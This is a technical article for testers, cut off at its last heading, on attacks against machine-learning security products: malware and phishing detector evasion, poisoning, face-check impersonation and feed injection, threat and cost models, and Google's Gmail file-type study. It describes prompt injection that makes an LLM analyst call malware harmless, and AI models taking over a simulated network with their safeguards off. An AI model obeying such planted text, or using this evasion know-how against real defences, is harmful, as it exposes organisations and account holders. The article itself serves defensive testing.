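# Attacks on machine learning in security products: evasion, poisoning and impersonation of users

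## How learned detectors and identity checks decide, and where attackers act

Many security products have a learned component, a part whose decisions come from a model trained on data. An antivirus engine scores a file as malicious or harmless, a mail service separates phishing from ordinary email, and a bank's app checks that the face in front of the phone belongs to the account holder. Some security teams also give files, logs and alerts to a large language model, which returns a verdict or a summary. A model used this way is an LLM analyst.

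A learned component can fail through bugs or stolen passwords, like other software. It also has its own weakness, because its behaviour comes from statistical patterns in examples. An attacker can change the model's input, corrupt the examples it learns from, or imitate the person it is meant to recognise. The study of these attacks is called adversarial machine learning, and security products were among its earliest subjects. Researchers fooled spam filters in 2004 and poisoned a system that generated signatures for network worms in 2006, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy and common vocabulary for the field published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

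### From a file to a verdict

A static malware detector classifies a file without running it. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) released one in *EMBER2024* with its code and data, so readers can inspect every step.

Software first converts the file into 2,568 numbers, called features. Some measure how often each byte value occurs and how random the bytes look. Others record the file's size and header fields, the presence of 76 strings or string patterns, the number of certificates in its digital signature, and any errors from parsing it. The features then go to a model built from 500 rounds of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, then adds a small amount to a running total or subtracts one. The model converts the total into a score, and the product blocks the file if the score is above a threshold.

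The model has learned which combinations of features went with the label "malicious" in its training data, but nothing in this chain establishes what the program is for. The labels are also second-hand. Joyce and colleagues took them from VirusTotal, a service that runs each submitted file past about 70 antivirus products. They counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as benign if none did on a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They discarded the doubtful files.

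A detector misses an attack when it scores a malicious file below the threshold, and raises a false alarm when it scores a harmless file above it. The EMBER2024 model, trained on a year of files and tested on files from the following twelve weeks, caught 94.48% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

That figure describes ordinary malware. The model had more trouble with malware that existing antivirus products had missed than with malware from unfamiliar families. The same team collected 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product had flagged at first and mixed them with the harmless test files. On this mixture, the model's average precision, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all threshold settings, was 0.57 out of 1. On 2,709 files from malware families absent from its training data, it scored 0.90, even though malware made up a smaller share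 of that mixture.

### From a face to a match

A face check works the same way with different features. The product compares a new camera image with a reference image of the account holder, which may come from enrolment or an identity document. A neural network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures what distinguishes the face. *Explaining Bias in Deep Face Recognition via Image Characteristics* (2022) uses encoders that produce 512 numbers per face and compares two faces by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. If the similarity reaches the threshold, the product accepts the two images as the same person. Some systems, such as *FaceNet* (2015), measure distance instead and accept a pair when the distance is small enough.

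An identity check can make two errors: a false match, which accepts two different people as one, and a false non-match, which rejects the right person. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) uses the usual definitions of their rates. The false match rate is the proportion of impostor pairs (images of two different people) whose similarity reaches the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the proportion of genuine pairs that fall short of it. Papers often quote the equal error rate, the value at which the two rates are the same. It is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to setting up a product, because the two errors are seldom equally harmful. In Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), Patrick Grother of NIST said that a phone that fails to recognise its owner causes an inconvenience and a second attempt, while a higher false match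 rate makes the system less secure.

Requirements therefore fix the false match rate and let the false non-match rate vary. A revision of NIST's identity guidelines tightened the permitted false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation from faces, summarises the rules of NIST and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, as requiring that 0.01% limit and recommending a false non-match rate under 5%. The best systems keep false non-matches under 1% at that limit, but a service with a million genuine logins a day would still reject up to 10,000 of them at the first attempt.

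A tester can't reuse one model's threshold for another. *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks* (2023) tuned several open face models to a false match rate of 0.1% on a single data set, and the threshold on cosine distance came out at 0.498 for ArcFace and 0.146 for VGG-Face. At those thresholds, ArcFace rejected 5.1% of genuine pairs and VGG-Face rejected 31.8%. A tester also needs enough impostor pairs to measure the false match rate. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a well-known test set, contains 3,000 impostor pairs, so the expected number of false matches at a rate of 0.01% is 0.3, which is too few to measure the rate. It would take about 100,000 pairs to expect ten.

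The false match rate is measured by comparing photographs of different people, none of whom was trying to look like anyone else. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is therefore the chance that the system accepts a random stranger. It doesn't estimate how often a mask or a doctored video would succeed.

### Why the threshold cannot simply come down

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks, but it can also block many harmless files, because these vastly outnumber malicious ones.

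Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 attachments a day, and 1,000 of them are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malware and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless files. Each day it raises 990 correct alarms and 999 false ones (0.1% of 999,000), and misses 10 malicious files. About half of all alarms are wrong, even though both rates look excellent.

Now suppose the company lowers the threshold to catch those ten, and the false-alarm rate rises to 1%. The product then raises 9,990 false alarms a day, 8,991 more than before. Even if it catches all ten files, that is about 900 extra false alarms for each. If an analyst needs five minutes per alarm, the false ones alone take more than 800 hours of work a day. If the product blocks files automatically, nearly 10,000 legitimate attachments a day fail to arrive.

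Real detectors face the same trade-off. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) quotes results for the first EMBER model, a predecessor of the one described above, at two settings. The model caught about 93% of malware with a false-alarm rate under 0.1%, and about 98.2% with a rate under 1%. The last two rows of the table show these figures applied to the same million attachments, with the false-alarm rates taken at their upper limits.

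| Setting | Malware caught | Malware missed | False alarms | Correct share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, 0.1% false alarms | 990 | 10 | 999 | 50% |
| Example, threshold lowered, 1% false alarms | 990 to 1,000 | 0 to 10 | 9,990 | 9% |
| First EMBER model, 0.1% false alarms | 930 | 70 | 999 | 48% |
| First EMBER model, 1% false alarms | 982 | 18 | 9,990 | 9% |

Moving the EMBER model from its stricter setting to its looser one catches 52 more files and raises about 170 more false alarms for each additional file caught. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, which is lower than any rate in the table.

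To evade a detector, a malicious file only has to score below the threshold, so it can still look somewhat suspicious. The fewer false alarms a product can tolerate, the higher its threshold must be and the more room attackers have beneath it. In an identity check the direction is reversed, so lowering the threshold admits more impostors and raising it locks out more customers.

### Four points of attack

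The most direct attack is evasion, which means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case involving a commercial phishing detector that examines web pages as images. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to mislead it, simply by cropping, masking or blurring parts of the picture. When the input is a malicious program, the altered version must still run and do its harm. An attack that changes the real object, such as the program itself, is called a problem-space attack. Altering only the numbers computed from the object is easier, but the result may not correspond to any real file.

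Attackers can also act earlier through poisoning, which means corrupting training data, labels or updates so that the model learns something wrong. Around 2016, attackers sent Gmail millions of emails intended to confuse its spam filter so that later malicious mail would pass. In another incident, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, which caused that family to be misclassified. Public data sets take their labels from VirusTotal, so such errors can spread to them. A more selective form of poisoning plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model err whenever a chosen pattern appears. The attacker needs access during training to plant the rule, and later to put the pattern into the file or image that should get through.

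Attackers can also target the evidence an identity check uses to establish who someone is. In impersonation, an attacker presents evidence that makes the check accept them as a particular legitimate user. ID.me, a company that verified applicants for several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, including the use of masks, deepfakes, and photos or videos of other people. NIST's taxonomy classifies these cases as evasion. It is useful for testers to separate impersonation from other evasion, because a malware author only needs the malware to be judged harmless, while an impersonator has to match a specific person.

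An attacker can get that match in two ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a forgery, such as a photo, a screen or a mask, to a real camera or sensor. In feed substitution, the attacker replaces the camera or microphone signal with prepared media, bypassing the sensor. Products try to stop both with a liveness check, which tests whether the sample comes from a living person who is present. The biometrics industry calls feed substitution an "injection attack", and the current revision of NIST's identity guidelines adds requirements for detecting it, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

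Prompt injection is the placing of text in material that a language model reads, in order to steer the model's output. For example, a malicious script might contain a comment stating that the security team has already approved the file and that the reviewer should report it as harmless. A conventional detector processes the comment as a few more bytes, but an LLM analyst may follow it. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to the design of these models, which receive instructions and data through one channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. They call the attack indirect prompt injection when the person using the model is honest and a third party wrote the material, which is the case that concerns an LLM analyst.

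### What the attacker knows

The same attack can be easy or hard depending on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters. NIST's wider definition also includes knowledge of its training data and design. Few real attackers know all of this, but testers assume they do to see how the product holds up in the worst case. NIST's definition also covers adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs to beat a defence they know about.

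In a black-box attack, the attacker has no inside knowledge and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. If the product returns a score, the attacker can see whether each small change helped. A bare "blocked" or "allowed" reveals much less but is still enough for an attack. Recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues, though limiting queries makes these attacks harder.

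A gray-box attack, in NIST's terms, falls between white-box and black-box attacks because the attacker has partial knowledge of the system. For example, the attacker might know how a detector computes its features but not how it weights them. This is probably the sensible starting assumption for any product built on a published feature set such as EMBER's.

An attacker who cannot query the product freely can use a transfer attack, which means training or obtaining a substitute model, working out an attack on it with full access, and then using the result on the real one. This often succeeds because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between categories, so keeping a model's parameters secret gives only limited protection. Researchers got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint in a similar way, by training a copy of its model and using what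 they learned from it.

### Predictive and generative systems

NIST's taxonomy divides AI systems into predictive and generative. Predictive systems, such as the malware detector and the face check, sort inputs into categories or estimate a number. Generative systems produce content, and they include an LLM analyst even when it outputs only the word "malicious". Attackers can poison both kinds. Evasion in the strict sense applies to predictive systems and prompt injection to generative ones, so a product that combines a detector with an LLM analyst needs testing for both attacks.

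Vassilev and colleagues find no complete defence for either predictive or generative AI. Many published defences against evasion looked strong until they were seriously tested, and one team circumvented 13 of them. The approaches that have held up best reduce accuracy or need more computing time, and Vassilev and colleagues consider it an open problem to build a model that resists evasion while staying accurate. Another obstacle is theoretical, since reliably detecting manipulated inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. For generative AI, they conclude that current measures against indirect prompt injection do not fully protect against all attack techniques. They suggest that designers assume such attacks are possible wherever a model reads untrusted material, and limit what the model can access and do.

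## Choosing which attackers to test against

No known defence stops every attack on a learned component, so a tester has to decide which attackers the product should withstand. A threat model records that decision by describing an attacker's goal, knowledge, access, number of tries and budget. It also makes test results easier to interpret. For example, an attack that takes 10,000 queries hardly matters if the product locks the user out after five, but it matters a great deal if the product answers unlimited queries.

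In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users, with full access to those systems. They found that attackers rarely succeed on the first attempt, even when they know every software component and the model's parameters. Many of the weaknesses were in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so a threat model needs to describe the whole product.

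Costs belong in it too. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers only try to evade a detector if they expect to gain more than they spend, and that spending includes people's time. For an attacker who wants money, a simple version of the sum is:

expected profit = n × (p × V − c) − F

Here n is the number of targets, p the chance of success against each, V the value of a success, c the cost per target and F the one-off cost of preparing the attack. The defender only has to lower p until the attack is no longer profitable. The two examples below use invented figures, which a tester would replace with the product's own.

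### An email attachment filter

The company from the previous section, which receives a million attachments a day, might face an attacker who sends ransomware to many companies at once.

The attacker's goal is to get a working malicious file past the filter and have one employee, no matter which, open it.

The attacker can assume that a trained model scans the attachments, and can often learn which filtering service a company uses from its public mail-routing records. The attacker doesn't know the model's parameters or threshold, so this is a gray-box attack.

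Anyone can email a company, so its filter has to accept input from strangers. However, the sender never sees a score and may only learn that an attack succeeded when the malware connects back. An attacker who can buy the same product can test files on a private copy and get a verdict each time, without the company seeing the failures.

The number of tries an attacker gets depends on whether they work against the live filter or a private copy. Against the live filter, they may get a handful of variants through before someone notices the campaign and blocks it. On a private copy, the limit could be thousands, unless the vendor restricts use. A tester should model both cases.

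To set the attacker's budget, suppose altering the malware takes $5,000 of skilled work. An attacker who targets 1,000 companies with it spends $5 on each. A spy who wants only this company's documents spends the full $5,000 on one target, but may also value success far more. The tester could reasonably allow two weeks of a malware author's time and the price of a licence.

### A selfie check at account opening

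In a bank's app, each new customer photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie. The attacker is a fraud group with 200 stolen identities.

The group's goal is impersonation, so each selfie must match one particular person's document and pass the liveness check. The group supplies both the selfie and the document image and can alter either, whereas at login the bank would compare the selfie with an image it already held. The threat model should leave out real customers who open accounts and then sell them, because their faces match their documents and no face check can catch them.

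Group members can install the app and study its instructions, but they don't know the face model or its threshold. They can practise on open face models and hope the result transfers. They also control the phone, so they can use both presentation attacks and feed substitution. The app shows them whether they passed and perhaps a hint, such as to move closer.

Suppose the app allows three tries per application. A new identity resets the counter, so the group has up to 600 tries. If 600 random strangers each made one try, at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the bank could expect 0.06 wrong acceptances. But if the group has a forgery that succeeds on 2% of tries, the chance of success on each application is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, and the group can expect to open about 12 accounts.

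If an account is worth $500, each identity costs $5 and the forgery tools cost $2,000, the group makes a profit of nearly $2,900. If the forgery's success rate were halved to 1%, the group would get about six accounts and lose $30. Limiting the group to 50 identities would also make the attack unprofitable, without any change to the face model. The group would spend $2,250 to get about three accounts, worth $1,500.

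### What attackers do to phishing detectors

Much of the research on evasion assumes a more technical attacker, who computes gradients. A gradient shows how fast the model's error rises as each number in the input changes. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks of this kind, uses it as follows:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

One attack changes every number in an input by the same small amount, each in whichever direction increases the model's error relative to the correct label. The attacker needs the model's parameters or a substitute model that behaves similarly.

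Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely do this because easier methods work. They searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also studied the commercial phishing detector described in the previous section, which analysed hundreds of thousands of web pages in July 2022 and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers inspected about half of these to find the 100 altered pages. The other 98% of the pages they inspected were marked uncertain for ordinary reasons, such as an unfamiliar logo.

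The phishers made simple changes to the 100 evasive pages, sometimes several on one page. They altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped the logo or other content on 20. They left out the company's name on 16 pages and the logo on 13. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades.

However, the sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. Analysts would never have seen a malicious page that it confidently scored as harmless, so the study cannot show how often attackers evaded the detector this way or how they did it.

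A 2021 contest gives a better idea of how much effort evasion takes. Contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors, which returned a score for every query. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winners used 320 queries, while the fourth-placed team used 9,982. But the winning pair made their last submission on day 42, and the person who came third, with 608 queries, had finished by day 12. A tester who counted only queries would have concluded that the winners' attack took the least effort, although it drew on extensive expertise and probably far more labour.

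Attackers also face more than one model. Facebook's spam defences check whether an action is automated, whether the account is legitimate and whether it behaves like a normal user, and only then examine the content. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer blocked them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Attack methods that need thousands of consistent responses therefore work poorly here.

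Few published experiments resemble this. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% used image data, 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 20% tested a real system. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues added that only three gave the cost of an attack or defence in dollars.

### How much access outsiders get

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) examines how often companies give outsiders the access that published attacks require. It draws on a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, about one in seven of them in cybersecurity.

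Training data was closed to outsiders in 71.6% of cases and public in 6.6%. But 10% of respondents with closed training data had taken more than three-quarters of it from public sources. An attacker could corrupt the public data before the company collects it.

The table compares the number of queries that respondents allowed outsiders with the number that published black-box evasion attacks needed.

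| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries. Few respondents set a limit in that range, but systems with a higher limit or none are open to the same attacks. Counting all three groups, about 29% of respondents allow at least 100 queries.

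Grosse and colleagues worked out which attacks each system's access rules would permit. White-box evasion was possible in 4.1% of systems and black-box evasion in 34.6%. In 4.7%, an outsider could have planted a backdoor through the training data and later triggered it.

These are averages across industries, and a security product may differ. An email filter has to accept files from strangers, and anyone may be able to buy a copy of an antivirus engine. The survey is most useful as a list of questions for the product's own engineers: who can submit an input, how often, and what the product returns.

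### Network intrusion detection as a test case

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and raises an alert when the traffic looks like an attack. A version that uses machine learning typically summarises each flow (one exchange between two machines) as numbers such as its duration, packet count and packet sizes. Researchers have published many successful attacks on such systems. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reviews work from 2022 onwards and examines whether an outsider could carry out these attacks.

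An attacker on an infected machine can pad packets, send more of them, and delay them to make a flow last longer, but cannot control many other features of the traffic. The victim's machine determines the size, number and timing of its replies. A packet's length cannot be negative, and a flag already set to 1 cannot go higher. Changing the destination address would send the attack somewhere else. Features also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot lengthen a flow while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions.

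Most published attacks edit the numbers that the product computes from the traffic, but an outsider has no access to those numbers. A problem-space attack has to change the packets themselves. The changes must still produce the intended numbers after the product's own processing, and they must leave the underlying attack working. If the attacker falsifies a length in a packet's header, the receiving machine discards the packet, and rewriting the contents of a database attack will probably disable it.

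Attackers also have trouble getting feedback, since alerts go to the defender's staff. Some papers assume an attacker who controls the detection system and can read its outputs. As elShehaby and Matrawy point out, someone with that much control could simply try changes until one worked.

They identify three approaches that an outsider might manage, each with a drawback. One attack infers the detector's behaviour from side effects such as response times, but these also vary with network load, and the attacker has to stay on the network for a long time. Another trains a substitute model, but its designers assumed the attacker had half of the target's training data.

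The remaining approach is to make blind changes, without any knowledge or feedback. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024), in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, tested it on recorded traffic from an organisation with more than 300 machines. They padded malicious packets with random bytes and tested them against 48 detectors, over periods of eight days and four years. They were studying concept drift, the gradual change in traffic that leaves a trained model out of date. Under drift, the padding lowered detection rates overall, but in some cases it made the malicious traffic easier to catch. An attacker working blind cannot tell which has happened. For a tester, the experiment is easy to repeat and needs no assumptions about inside knowledge.

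elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether routine retraining interferes with a skilled attacker. They built three detectors, retrained them daily, and attacked them with full knowledge of the model. Accuracy fell sharply when that knowledge was current. When it was one day old, all three detectors stayed above 90%. The experiment covered three days of one data set, and the attacker never tried to allow for the retraining, so it is weak evidence for retraining as a defence. It does show that a threat model should state how fresh the attacker's knowledge is.

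If gradient attacks are impractical, resource-intensive defences against them may not be worthwhile. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) argues this from about 2,200 experiments. They compared small neural networks with deeper ones that had been trained on attacked examples with their correct labels, a defence called adversarial training. The preferred model had one hidden layer and used 30 input features instead of 123. The strongest attacks tested changed its answer in fewer than 30% of attempts, compared with more than 50% for the deeper models of the same type. It also detected ordinary attacks almost perfectly and took about eight seconds to train.

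Using fewer features makes sense, since it leaves an attacker fewer to manipulate. The case against adversarial training is weaker, because the comparison was between a small model without it and large models with it, which doesn't show what it would add to the small one. elShehaby and Matrawy also attribute part of their model's resistance to gradient masking, in which the model's internal functions often return a gradient of zero and so give the attack no direction to follow. Inputs that fool the model may still exist, and an adaptive attack could search for them without gradients.

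### Why skilled attacks may be more likely than they look

The evidence so far favours testing simple attacks first. There are three reasons not to stop there.

Skilled evasion may be rarely reported only because defenders seldom recognise it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that it is extremely difficult to tell whether an attacker made an evasive file or page by computing gradients or by guessing well. They wrote on their poster for the paper, "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)!"

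White-box attacks also become realistic when the parameters are public. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 7.7% of respondents said that anyone could access their model, and 48.1% fine-tuned models made by third parties. If the original model is available for download, an attacker can use it for a transfer attack on the product. Even then, the attacker does not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), a study of the model that identifies file types for Gmail, points out that an attacker can make random changes and keep whichever works best.

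The third reason is that AI is making skilled work cheaper. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take control of the network's research section. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). If a human specialist charged $100 an hour, $168 would buy less than two hours of their time.

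These results measure network intrusion. Neither model had to get a file past a trained detector or pass as someone else to a face recognition system. The conditions also helped the models, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was responding, and a setup error let them reach internal systems from the start. Their way of working does carry over to other attacks. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, as a person developing a new evasion method has to do.

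The safeguards may not remain an obstacle for long. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects models that anyone can download to reach this level during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. It advises organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

In the selfie example, the fraud group lost $30 when forgeries succeeded 1% of the time, so the defence was just good enough. If AI cuts the cost of preparing the forgery from $2,000 to $200, the same attack earns the group about $1,770, and the defence is no longer good enough.

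### A rule for what to test first

Testers should start with the cheapest attack that could achieve the attacker's goal with the access in the threat model, and move on to a costlier one when the product withstands it. They should stop when an attack would cost more than the attacker could gain. They should test an attack earlier if a single success would do exceptional damage, or if public parameters or new AI tools have made it cheaper.

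For the email filter, this means starting with malware that recently got through and with simple changes made without seeing the filter's verdicts. The tester then tries changes guided by verdicts from a private copy, then transfer attacks from a substitute model, and finally white-box attacks. For the selfie check, the tester starts with printed photos and replayed videos, then replaces the camera feed with prepared video, and then tries images optimised against a face model. If the bank uses a public face model, the tester should try the optimised images earlier, because the fraud group can download the model too.

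## Testing malware detectors with modified files

To test an email filter, a tester takes the malware author's part and alters a malicious file until the filter lets it through. Let x be a program that the detector catches, T the set of changes the attacker can make, f the detector's score and τ its threshold. The attacker wants:

a change t in T such that f(t(x)) < τ and t(x) still does what x did

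Checking the score is easy if the product returns one, but checking that the altered program still works is much harder, and many published tests have errors at this step. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so "still works" has to mean that the altered program passes a chosen set of tests.

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) ask anyone designing an attack with modified files to specify four things: which changes are available, which behaviour must survive them, whether the result would look normal to a person, and which automatic clean-up steps it must withstand, such as the removal of code that never runs.

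Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, would not insist on the last two requirements. They argue that no learned malware detector so far performs this kind of clean-up, and that an attacker who only has to get past a detector need not also fool an analyst. A tester can decide whether each requirement applies by checking how the product works. If the filter cleans attachments before scoring them, or if analysts review the borderline ones, the altered file has to survive the cleaning or the review too.

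### From features back to a working program

A detector converts a file x into a list of numbers called features, written φ(x). An attacker can search for a set of changes δ that brings the score of φ(x) + δ below the detection threshold, but usually can't turn the new list back into a program. Different programs can share the same features, and some lists of features correspond to no program. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

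The attacker therefore has to edit the program itself and accept whatever else the edit brings:

φ(t(x)) = φ(x) + δ + η

The extra term η stands for side-effect features. To add a call to a harmless system function, for example, the attacker must also supply valid parameters and import the code that the call depends on. These additions may raise or lower the score, and the attacker generally can't predict which.

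Suppose a detector adds up the weights of the features it finds in an app, blocks apps that score 1.0 or more, and gives a malicious app 1.2. Adding one harmless-looking feature would lower the score by 0.5, to 0.7. If the code that adds this feature also adds two others, with weights of 0.2 and 0.3, the score returns to 1.2 and the detector still blocks the app.

The side effects of modifying a file can be far larger than the intended change. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that copies pieces of code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. Scano and colleagues repaired and reran this attack and found that it altered an average of 913.5 components per app, compared with 8.6 for their own method, which inserts or disguises individual items.

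The feature calculation is still a useful first step for a tester who has the model's parameters. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a working evasive program can exist only if a successful feature change exists within the limits that real programs obey. If the tester can show that no permitted change lowers the score below the threshold, they don't need to build any files. This may be possible for a simple model, but for a complex one, a failed search doesn't prove that no such change exists.

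*Phantomware* (2026) points out that no attack is guaranteed to work against every detector with every program, because a detector may flag every working variant of a given program. This reveals little about any particular product, since even an unusable detector that flagged every file would defeat every attack.

### Searching for a change

An attacker who has the model's parameters can use the gradient to guide the search, repeatedly trying replacements where the gradient is largest and keeping the best one. For programs, the gradient is only a rough guide, because the attacker still has to find a real edit to the program that moves the features in approximately the direction it indicates.

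An attacker who doesn't have the detector's parameters can submit variants of a file and keep those that score lower. Many of these query-based attacks use a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to the best variants and combines them. The black-box version of DroidBreaker first discards changes that tend to break an app or barely affect its score. When it could see the scores, it evaded four research detectors in 96% of cases on average, using at most ten queries per app.

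In a transfer attack, the attacker needs data similar to the target's training data to train a substitute model, but sends nothing to the real product until the file is finished. Success depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target.

An attacker can use reinforcement learning to train a second model to choose the changes, rewarding it when the detector's score falls or a file passes. *REPLICANT* (2026) trains such a model for Android malware without access to the detector's parameters. Training can take a very large number of queries, so an attacker would want a private copy of the product. The trained model can then choose changes for new files.

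### The Gmail file-type study

Few published tests involve a product that people use. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Milad Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google, describe one they ran on Gmail.

Gmail scans attachments in stages because running the most advanced detectors on every one would take too much computing power. It first runs a fast check for signatures of known malware. File-type classifiers, including a neural network called Magika, then identify the kind of file, and Gmail passes it to a scanner that specialises in that kind. If an attacker can make Magika misclassify a PDF, the PDF scanner may never examine it.

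Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same parameters, so the team could make a white-box attack. They took 1,130 files, ten from each of the 113 types Magika recognised. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of any file, 512 each from the start, middle and end. When the attack could alter any of these bytes, changing five caused Magika to misclassify 90% of the files.

Some of those files would no longer have opened, so the team repeated the attack on seven formats, including PDF, ZIP, Word and Linux programs, changing only bytes that the format allows to vary, such as those in comments. The attack succeeded on 90% of files with 13 changed bytes, and on every file with more changes. This was only about eight more bytes than the attack needed without the restriction. The sample was small, at about 70 files if the team used ten of each type, as in the main set.

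They then asked what would happen if Google kept the parameters secret. An attacker could still train a substitute on similar data, so the team gathered 20 million files to train their own. With a single substitute, which differed from the target only in its random starting point and the order of its training data, changing ten bytes worked 35% of the time. Adding a second substitute helped considerably. The attacker looks for a change that fools all the substitutes, because such a change is more likely to fool another model trained for the same task. With enough substitutes, the attack became almost as effective as one on the target itself.

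Finally, with Google's permission, the team sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to one of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it. To improve its chances, they had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect, altered it to get past older file-type tools as well, and removed its ".pdf" extension, because Gmail appeared to send files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. The file still opened normally on one version of Linux. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the extension.

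This was a proof of concept. The 90% is the rate at which Magika mislabelled files, and the team does not report what share of malicious emails would get past Gmail as a whole.

In other respects, the study may understate the danger. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker finishes the malware before disguising it, but evading the detector might be easier for an attacker who planned for it from the start. The number of bytes changed is also a poor measure of effort, as they acknowledge, because an attacker who can change 13 bytes of a comment can usually change 1,000.

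### How a secret key protects the file-type model

The team first tried simpler defences, but an attacker with enough computing power could defeat each one. They changed the network's design, and then the positions from which it reads its 1,536 bytes. When these positions were hidden, an attacker with up to 4,096 substitute models succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker who first sent probe files to narrow down the positions needed fewer substitutes. The team also trained the public model so that its gradients pointed in different directions from the private model's, but attackers could train more models in the same way. Adversarial training gave some protection against small changes but reduced accuracy.

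The defence that Google deployed uses part of AES, a standard encryption method. The product divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with a secret key. Google trained the model on bytes scrambled with the same key, so the model never receives the original bytes.

The deployed version scrambles each block with a single round of AES, because the ten or more rounds of full AES would destroy the patterns that the model has to learn. Two files that begin with the same 16 bytes still begin with the same scrambled block, so the model can learn to recognise it. An attacker can build a substitute model with a different key, but a change chosen to mislead the substitute is scrambled differently under the real key and probably won't mislead the private model in the same way.

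In the team's main test of this defence, the attacker trained 512 substitute models with different keys. The last row of the table gives their result for a well-resourced attacker.

| What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Magika's parameters, free to alter any byte it reads | 5 | 90% |
| Magika's parameters, file format kept intact | 13 | 90% |
| One retrained substitute | 10 | 35% |
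| Many substitutes, against the model with a secret key | 50 | 20% |

The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Using more rounds made the model noticeably less accurate.

The defence works only while the key and the private model stay secret. An attacker who obtained both could attack the model directly, and one who could make enough queries could search for a change that fools the model without having either. Large changes sometimes fool the model even when they are random. If the key leaked, Google would have to retrain the model on bytes scrambled with a new key.

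Nasr and colleagues suspect that the method works here because file types differ so much. Malicious and harmless programs of the same type may differ more subtly, and scrambling could remove too much of what a detector needs to tell them apart. The 20% figure therefore may not carry over to a malware detector.

### Tests on commercial antivirus products

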